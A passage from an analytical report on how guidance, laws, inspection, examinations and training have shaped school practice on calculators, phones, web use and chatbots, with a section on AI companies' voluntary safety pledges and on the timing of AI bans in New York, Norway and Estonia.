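| Calculators, English primary schools, 1982 | Advice | Advisers, not only for calculators | Very little use | Stricter advice in 1998–99 |
| Calculators, English secondary schools, 1982 | Advice | Examination rules | 1% of teachers of 13- and 14-year-olds forbade them in 2007 | None |
| National Numeracy Strategy, England, 1999 | Non-statutory framework | Inspection, test target | Progress in mental arithmetic, little good use of calculators | None reported |
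| Website checklists, United States | Advice | None | Not measured | 48 of 50 universities still offered them in 2019–20 |
| Phones, Netherlands, 2024 | Voluntary agreement | Follow-up survey, possible law | 83.3% of secondary schools reported less use | None |
| Phones, England, 2024 | Guidance, statutory from June 2026 | Inspection from 2026 | 90% of secondary schools had limits by 2025, start dates unknown | None; ministers tightened it |
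| AI in schools, Australia, 2023 | Framework | None on schools | Not measured | None |
| AI in schools, England and Japan, 2023 | Guidance | Mostly none | Not measured | None |
| Calculators, first English national curriculum | Legal duty | A test paper that allowed them | Primary classrooms hardly used them | Removed from tests at 11 in 2014 |
| Web filters, United States, 2000 | Law | Discounts on internet access | Not measured | None |
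| Citing Wikipedia, Middlebury College, 2007 | Department ban | Course rules | Not measured | None reported |
| Phones, New York City, mid-2000s | School-system ban | Metal detectors in some buildings | Strict there, often ignored elsewhere | Lifted in 2015; new ban in 2025 |
| Phones, France, 2018 | Law | School discipline | Not measured | None |
| Phone storage, France, 2025 | Ministry scheme | Some local money | 8.5% of schools had applied it by early September | None, but a late start |
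| Digital tools, Swedish preschools, 2019 | Duty on preschools | None reported | Not measured | Removed in 2025 |
| AI textbooks, South Korea, 2025 | Ministry programme, optional by the launch | Public subsidy | 8.1% of pupils in adopting schools used them on more than ten days | Lost textbook status in 2025 |
| ChatGPT, New York City, Los Angeles and most of Australia, 2022–23 | Network block | Filtering software | Not measured | Lifted by 2024; both cities barred pupils from AI again in 2026 |

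Nobody measured practice in eight of the 17 cases. In the other nine, legal force was a poor predictor of whether practice changed. The clearest changes were in secondary-school calculator use, mental arithmetic and Dutch phone rules, and all of them followed non-binding texts. Primary teachers, however, largely ignored a legal duty on calculators.

Governments tend to legislate when they expect schools to resist and to issue guidance when they expect them to agree, so a higher success rate for guidance would not show that it works better than law. It is more useful to ask what helped the successful guidance. Examinations may have rewarded what it recommended, inspectors may have looked for it, teachers may have had training and materials, or most schools may have wanted to do it anyway.

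### Examinations

Examinations only partly explain when guidance on calculators changed practice in English schools. Teachers want their pupils to pass, so they have a reason to follow guidance that examinations reward. In secondary schools, examination boards came to allow calculators and teachers stopped forbidding them, but most primary pupils worked with pencil and paper even where the national test allowed calculators.

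In 1985 California's education department published a Mathematics Framework that asked teachers to spend less time on memorised procedures and more on discussing and understanding mathematics. The framework was "officially only advisory" for school districts (Cohen and Hill, 1998, *State Policy and Classroom Performance*). The state first tried to enforce it through textbooks. It rejected most of them, then approved most after partial revisions and a political fight. In 1993 and 1994 the state gave pupils a new test in the style of the framework, expecting low scores to push teachers to change their lessons.

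Cohen and Hill analysed a 1994 survey of 1,000 elementary school teachers. Those who had given the test reported slightly more of the lessons that the framework recommended, but just as many worksheets and computation drills as other teachers. Only the teachers who found the test useful reported more of the new practice and less of the old, and many of them probably sympathised with the reform already.

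This was a mild form of exam pressure. The state published results only for whole schools, and the governor cancelled the test after two years of controversy. A test that decides a pupil's university place would presumably have more effect.

Examination boards mostly influence chatbot use by penalising malpractice, which gives schools a strong reason to pass on official advice about honesty. Few examinations, if any, reward a pupil for using a chatbot well, so schools have no similar reason to pass on advice about good use.

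### Inspection

The National Numeracy Strategy is the best evidence that inspection can change practice, because inspectors paid close attention to mental arithmetic and reported clear progress in it. Inspectors also complained for years that teachers neglected calculators, but without similar success. A complaint in a national report has no consequences for an individual school. Ofsted's 2026 post on phones gave heads a much stronger reason to follow the guidance, because it tied the guidance to their own school's inspection result. Nobody has yet measured whether fewer pupils use phones as a result.

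Inspection also works better when inspectors can easily see whether advice is being followed. An inspector can see a phone in a pupil's hand or watch ten minutes of mental arithmetic. To find out whether pupils are using chatbots to avoid thinking, the inspector would have to read their drafts and question them about their work.

### Training and materials

In California, only one kind of training had a much stronger link with teachers' practice than the test did. These workshops taught teachers to use "replacement units", which covered a topic such as fractions over a few weeks of lessons, or gave similar help with particular topics. Teachers who attended them reported about 0.75 SD more of the practice that the framework recommended, enough to move an average teacher to about the 77th percentile, and about 0.4 SD less conventional practice, such as worksheets.

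Workshops on general themes had no clear link with either, even when teachers spent a lot of time in them. Yet about 45% of teachers had attended one on cooperative learning (having pupils work in groups) in the year before the survey, compared with 41% for workshops on replacement units. About half of those who went to any workshop spent a day or less there.

Teachers chose their own workshops, so enthusiasts may have chosen the ones on new units. Cohen and Hill reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by allowing for teachers' attitudes to the reform and their earlier training. A harder problem is that teachers described their own lessons. In an earlier study, *A Revolution in One Classroom* (1990), Cohen observed a teacher he called Mrs. Oublier, who believed she had revolutionised her mathematics teaching. He found that much of it was still traditional.

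Pupils' scores are a useful check because they don't depend on teachers' opinions of their own lessons. Schools where every surveyed teacher had used one replacement unit scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than schools where none had, after Cohen and Hill allowed for poverty and school conditions. However, the test matched the framework, so it favoured pupils who had practised that kind of problem. The averages also came from four or fewer teachers in each school.

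The units helped because they gave teachers something specific to do in their next lessons. Cobb and Jackson (2010) distinguish between the "what" of an education policy, which is how teachers or heads should work differently, and the "how", which is the support that helps them do it. A target for test scores provides neither. The Numeracy Strategy gave teachers a framework for daily lessons, but its advice on calculators was mostly warnings. England's AI policy paper lacks even a "what" on pupils' use of AI, because it leaves the main decision to schools.

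The lateral reading lessons, which came with teacher training, also fit the explanation. South Korea does not fit, because its education ministry budgeted generously for training and most surveyed teachers still stopped using the AI textbooks. Many thought the textbooks were little better than printed books, which training could not have fixed.

The Dutch phone agreement is a different kind of exception, because it changed practice with little more than practical advice from the ministry. Teachers don't need training to have pupils leave their phones in a locker. Training matters most when following guidance means teaching differently, as it does with most advice on using AI well.

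If California's experience applies to teacher training on AI, a general talk on AI in education will change little, while a workshop on using a chatbot in next month's French Revolution unit might change that unit. No one seems to have compared the two kinds of training.

### What schools already wanted

The Dutch agreement called for something that most schools wanted and many said they were already doing. In France, by contrast, most heads in the union's survey did not plan to adopt the phone storage scheme.

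Teachers who agreed with guidance did not always change their practice. Far more primary teachers supported calculators than used them. Agreeing with advice takes no effort, but using a calculator well means replanning the lesson.

A school that is willing to act may still wait until others do. Some Dutch schools did this over phones, and other schools may do the same over AI homework. An agreement among neighbouring schools may therefore achieve more than sending each school the same advice separately.

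### Cause and effect

The main weakness of the evidence is that guidance may have changed nothing where it asked for what schools already wanted. Almost no case has a comparison group, so guidance may have followed practice instead of leading it. The Dutch case has surveys from before and after the guidance, which is better than most, but phone use in lessons might have fallen anyway as alarm about phones grew. English examination boards may have allowed calculators partly because secondary schools already had them.

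Levers are also often used together. The Numeracy Strategy combined several, and no one can say how much each contributed. In California, Cohen and Hill analysed the curriculum workshops, the replacement units and teachers' training for the new test together. Each still had its own link with higher scores, although the links for the two kinds of training were weaker. This suggests that each lever added something to the others.

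Among the studies with the best comparison groups, the lateral reading trial tested a set of lessons and the American study of phone pouches tested a product, but neither tested official guidance. An education authority could test new guidance cheaply by sending it to half its districts a year before the others and surveying teachers in both halves.

### Voluntary pledges by AI companies

Governments also use soft law with the companies that build AI systems. Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance* summarises a database of 634 AI soft law programmes from 2001 to 2019, compiled by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University. Governments and other public bodies created 36% of them. Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation, and a committee or an internal procedure was enough to count. The share with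 an effective mechanism is probably smaller. The database ends three years before ChatGPT's release.

Organizations other than governments can also give people a reason to follow non-binding guidance. According to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, researchers who want to publish stem cell work in a top journal must show that they followed agreed standards, which has proved a powerful incentive. Examination boards have similar influence over schools.

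#### The 2023 White House commitments

The most detailed check on companies covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from leading AI developers in 2023. Seven companies signed in July and eight in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 judgements, and the whole team settled the rest.

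The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label or watermark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
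| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights, the files that hold a trained model | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives Palantir full marks in the detailed scores and zero in the summary. The top score overstates how well the companies did, since half of them made no audio or image models and mostly got the points automatically. The other half still averaged 84%.

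A score measures what a company disclosed, which may be less than what it did. A company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights, and only the commitment on public reporting required it to publish anything. Scores can also overstate a company's compliance, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when the company also did things that contradicted those steps.

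Companies, like schools, seem to have complied most readily where they had their own reasons to. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the way the first group worked. If so, the pledges mostly described existing good practice rather than changing what companies did, which may also be true of the Dutch phone agreement.

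#### Why companies differ from schools

Schools answer to an authority that can inspect them, fund them and publish their pupils' results, but the White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies' 2023 commitments. Companies can also rewrite their own promises, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. When one weakens its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

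The two also differ in who benefits from compliance. A head who gets phones out of lessons has calmer lessons, whatever other schools do. A company that pauses work on a risky model bears the cost of the pause, while everyone, including its rivals, shares any gain in safety. A common date was enough for Dutch schools because few of them had much to gain from breaking the agreement. It's less likely to be enough for companies, because each would do best if the others paused and it didn't.

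The pledges made since 2023 fit this pattern. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model. Eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. They add that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements. Unless legislators ask for clearer wording, those requirements will be hard to enforce.

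By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some companies now made a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about the index's grades, but anyone can check changes to a published pledge by comparing the old and new wording.

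#### The September 2026 accord

In September 2026 six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the White House. Its four points include independent audits and stronger internal controls, and it keeps the United States on a self-regulatory path, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027.

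Wang and colleagues had recommended specific commitments that the public can check, and the deadlines partly meet that recommendation. By January, anyone should be able to ask whether each company has an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work. A company could meet the January deadline without changing much in practice, as Ohio's school districts could when they had to adopt AI policies.

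## Whether bans and guidance came too early or too late

Examinations and training can help guidance change practice, but an education authority still has to decide when to issue it. The timing is difficult because officials seldom know what harm a technology does while it is still easy to change the technology or how people use it, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that the effects of a new technology are hard to see while it is still developing. They appear only once companies have built it into products and many people rely on it, and that reliance makes it hard to change. A Swedish municipality that refused to buy school laptops in 2010 would have had no proof that they harmed reading. By 2026 ministers suspected that they did, but pupils already had the laptops and the government was buying books to replace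 them.

### Dates for calculators, the web, phones and chatbots

The table follows each technology in one place. "Sound evidence" means research with a comparison group, wherever it was done. The dates of wide use are rough, especially for calculators and the web.

| Technology | Wide use by pupils | First official act | First sound evidence | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculators, England | About 1980, mostly at home | 1982, Cockcroft's advice | 1986, pooled studies | Barred from tests at 11 since 2014; allowed in much of GCSE mathematics |
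| The web, United States | About 2000 | 2000, filtering law | 2019, trial of lateral reading lessons | Filtering law still in force |
| Phones, New York City | Mid-2000s | Mid-2000s, ban on bringing them | 2015, English study of bans | Ban on use in the school day since 2025 |
| Chatbots, New York City | By 2025 | January 2023, network block | July 2024, Turkish trial | One-year moratorium up to eighth grade from September 2026 |

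In every row of the table, officials acted before sound evidence arrived, by about four years for calculators, 19 for the web, ten for phones and a year and a half for chatbots. The calculator gap overstates how little officials knew, because Cockcroft's committee could already read many individual American studies. The web gap is between a law about obscene images and a trial about unreliable websites, which addressed different fears. On filters, the best evidence is still Ofsted's visits to 35 schools.

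New York City acted fastest on ChatGPT when it knew least about it. The city blocked the chatbot about five weeks after its release on 30 November 2022 and lifted the block four and a half months later. The Turkish trial came out 14 months after that, when the city had no policy in force. Citywide guidance arrived in March 2026, nearly 40 months after the release and 20 months after the trial.

### Whether the early bans were overreactions

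Critics of the early bans can point out that officials themselves lifted the first blocks within about a year. In *My Six-Year-Old Told Me to Say No to AI*, Illingworth (2026) wrote of the new American bans that education had "run this experiment before". In an Estonian study from early 2024, 90% of upper secondary pupils had used AI for learning. Ten months later, 47% of teachers in the same study had never used it in their work, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). A block on school wifi does little when pupils are that far ahead of their teachers in using AI.

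The fear behind the chatbot blocks turned out to be reasonable. Pupils in the Turkish trial who practised with a plain chatbot, the kind most pupils could get in early 2023, did worse once it was taken away. New York's block also had few downsides and was easy to reverse, as Collingridge recommended for decisions made with little knowledge of their effects. The city could have used the time to write guidance or test chatbots in a few schools, but it published neither guidance nor test results before lifting the block.

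### Whether late action on phones was the costly error

Several American officials now cite phones as their reason for acting early on AI. At New York City's September 2026 education announcement, the state senator Jabari Brisport, a former mathematics teacher, said that New York had "more than a decade of evidence and research" when it banned phones, and that he was happy not to be "waiting a decade again" (*Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, New York City Mayor's Office, 2026). He also recalled Photomath, an app that solved a photographed problem and showed every step. He said it appeared four or five years before ChatGPT and that the education department gave teachers no guidance on it. If he is right, the city's delay on AI began well before 2022.

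Friedler and Turner Lee (2025) had made the same argument ten months earlier in *Schools Went After Cellphones. Now It’s Time to Ban Generative AI*. They wrote that because people took years to recognise the risks of phones, schools should immediately stop pupils using generative AI for essays, homework, studying and coding until its effects are known and safeguards exist. They would exempt lessons about AI itself.

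The strongest argument that phone bans came too late concerns habits. By the time most American states acted on phones, families expected to be able to reach their children all day, and schools needed pouches, lockers and staff time to separate pupils from a device they had carried for years. A rule made before the habit formed would have been cheaper to enforce.

New York's history doesn't fit this account, though. The city banned phones early, enforced the rule unevenly and lifted it in 2015, the year the English study reported gains. The delay elsewhere also seems to have done little harm to grades, because the measured gains from school bans are small.

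The Turkish trial is better evidence for restricting chatbots than the comparison with phones, because it measured a loss of learning directly. A ban that lasts until researchers know the effects of chatbots makes those effects harder to study, because it removes the supervised classroom use that researchers would want to observe.

Officials can also find a precedent for adopting technology quickly. Estonia launched a programme called AI Leap in February 2025 to bring generative AI into upper secondary schools. *Education Futures in the Making*, a study of the expert group behind it, reports that the government explicitly presented it as a continuation of Tiger Leap, which had put computers and the internet into Estonian schools in the 1990s. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports that Estonian 15-year-olds came first in Europe in mathematics and science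 in the 2025 tests. That does not show that Tiger Leap worked, and the pupils sat the tests before AI Leap gave its app to students. At the New York press conference, the council member Rita Joseph recalled the mistakes schools had made with educational software "when we moved too fast". Governments will tend to restrict or adopt AI depending on whether they remember phones or Tiger Leap.

### Whether early guidance is harmless but often wrong

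Early guidance is at least easy to replace. In June 2024, *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI*, from Norway's education directorate (Udir), advised school owners, mostly municipalities, to judge whether an AI tool was suitable for the youngest pupils. Two years later the government set national age limits, which took that decision away from school owners.

Norway may have relied on advice for phones as well. Labour members of a Norwegian parliamentary committee referred in 2025–26 to national "recommendations" on phones, although Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026), like many reports, describes a smartphone ban in 2024. Foreign officials who cite Norway as having banned phones may be citing non-binding guidance.

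Poor guidance can do harm. The website checklists that Reich criticises kept taking up lesson time for as long as nobody revised them. Such guidance can also make officials feel that they have dealt with a subject when they have not.

It is hard to judge how much of the early AI guidance was wrong, because much of it is too vague to test. No experiment could refute advice to use AI safely and responsibly. Researchers could show that the checklists misled pupils only because the checklists gave specific instructions. An authority can learn from its early guidance only if that guidance is specific enough to be proved wrong.

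### Why the earlier cases may mislead

An ordinary school calculator does much the same sums today as it did in 1985, so the pooled results from 1986 are still useful to headteachers. In Collingridge's dilemma, authorities learn more about a technology as they lose control over it, but some knowledge about chatbots goes out of date within months. Authorities therefore gain less by waiting than they did with calculators, although findings about habits such as copying should last longer than findings about error rates.

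Calculators mainly affected mathematics, so an examination board could settle much of the question by changing its mathematics papers. Chatbots affect every subject, and pupils mostly use them where teachers can't see.

Chatbots are easier to control than older devices in one respect, because a company can change its chatbot for every user overnight. Nobody could do that with the calculators in pupils' bags. Pupils' habit of asking for the answer is harder to change. ChatGPT also spread so fast that the early period, when control should be easy, lasted months instead of years.

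### Fixed review dates and rules that expire

Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that many readers reduce Collingridge's advice to watching for errors and choosing what is easy to correct. He also recommended keeping several options open, so that nobody depends on a single technology, and using many small units rather than a few large ones with specialised, expensive equipment. South Korea's national textbook programme did nearly the opposite. Education authorities have since tried several cheaper ways to keep their options open on AI.

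Australia scheduled annual reviews of its AI framework for schools. Ministers endorsed the first review 18 months after releasing the framework, and the taskforce that wrote the framework also reviewed it. The IEU, a union of teachers in non-government schools, had asked in *New AI framework for schools can be further improved* for changes on workload, consultation and the commercial encroachment of AI. The taskforce's six areas of national work included workload and market power. However, the Australian Department of Education lists only a project to scope "potential research" on whether AI helps pupils learn. A scheduled review makes officials meet, but they learn little from it unless somebody has collected data beforehand.

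The bans in New York and Los Angeles expire after one school year. Mamdani called New York's "a finite one-year policy". A permanent ban continues if officials do nothing, but they must defend an expiring one again to keep it. In April 2027, the Technology in Schools Coalition, a new body of pupils, parents, teachers, union representatives and experts, is due to recommend what should follow.

That gives it about seven months of experience, which is probably too little to detect the harm that matters most. In the Chinese study of AI and homework, the full fall in entrance exam marks took about two years to appear. The ban also covers every pupil up to eighth grade, so the city has no comparison group of similar pupils without a ban. The coalition may be able to tell whether teachers and parents liked the moratorium, but it is unlikely to be able to tell whether children learned more under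 it.

### Pilots with a comparison group

New York's high school pilots could in principle provide a comparison. They cover at most 50,000 pupils, about 5% of the school system, according to the NYC Mayor's Office, and each pupil may join only one pilot. Samuels promised "real monitoring built in from day one", but the New York City Public Schools page for families says the city is still developing "a limited evaluation plan".

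Any high school may apply, so the pilot schools will probably be more interested in AI than the others. If more apply than the cap allows, the city could choose by lottery and compare the schools that won places with those that didn't. The effects may still be too small to detect, because a pupil who uses the writing tool Quill for the permitted 15 minutes a week will spend about nine hours on it in a 36-week school year.

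Estonia has gone further. Apolitical's case study *AI Leap* describes an app that the programme built with OpenAI and the University of Tartu for students in grades 10 and 11. The app is based on ChatGPT, but when a student asks for an essay on Greek gods, it first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. The developers test it against 19 criteria for good tutoring and adjust it where it falls short. Teachers received commercial AI tools and training from August 2025, and about 900 students tried the app that autumn. The rest gained access in late January 2026, after parliament changed the law to allow it.

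The University of Tartu is running a large randomised trial of the app with Stanford University and OpenAI, using chat logs, standardised tests and measures of persistence and motivation. Results on learning are due by the end of 2026. Two of the three partners helped to build the app, so it will matter whether they publish results for everything they planned to measure. The programme also offered the app to every upper secondary school from the start, so few students without access are available for comparison, and all students could use ordinary ChatGPT as well.

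So far Estonia has learned how many students use the app. By March 2026, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 students had activated accounts, and just under half of those, or fewer than one in five of all students, used it each week. Between 64% and 90% had already been using commercial chatbots. Students who tested the app liked being asked questions, but it has to compete with chatbots that give the answers it withholds.

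AI Leap has also published a risk assessment by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics, meant to identify overlooked risks while the programme can still change. AI Leap calls the assessment independent, though the centre belongs to the university that helped design the app.

e-Estonia's *AI Leap 2025* set out plans to extend the programme to vocational schools and a new intake in September 2026, before the trial was due to report. But the programme's chief operations officer, Laura Kalda, told an Irish parliamentary committee that it was "not approaching primary school students just yet" and would wait for an impact study, according to the Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. Taking part is voluntary, and the pilot year cost €4 million, half of it from private partners, so Estonia could abandon the app far more cheaply than South Korea abandoned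 its textbooks.

### Limits by age

An age limit lets an authority act early on some pupils while it learns from others. Since late August 2026, Norway has barred pupils aged 6 to 13 from using generative AI at school (Stan, 2026, *Norway is banning generative AI in elementary schools starting this autumn*). Pupils aged 14 to 16 may use it under a teacher's direct supervision, and the government encourages those aged 17 and over to use it appropriately. Prime Minister Støre justified the ban by saying that AI lets children skip steps in learning to read, write and do mathematics. He also thought earlier governments had given digital media too much weight, according to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*.

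The argument for restricting the youngest pupils first is that mistakes with them are harder to repair. A 16-year-old who starts using a chatbot a year late can probably catch up, but a child who never learns to write a paragraph unaided has a more serious problem. The calculator studies partly support this, since the only clear loss they found was among 9- and 10-year-olds, but they do not justify any particular age limit for chatbots.

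Norway has published no results from the first term of its AI limits, and may find them hard to produce. Researchers could study phone bans there because schools had adopted them in different years, but the AI limits began everywhere at once. A staggered start would have given the government a comparison group.
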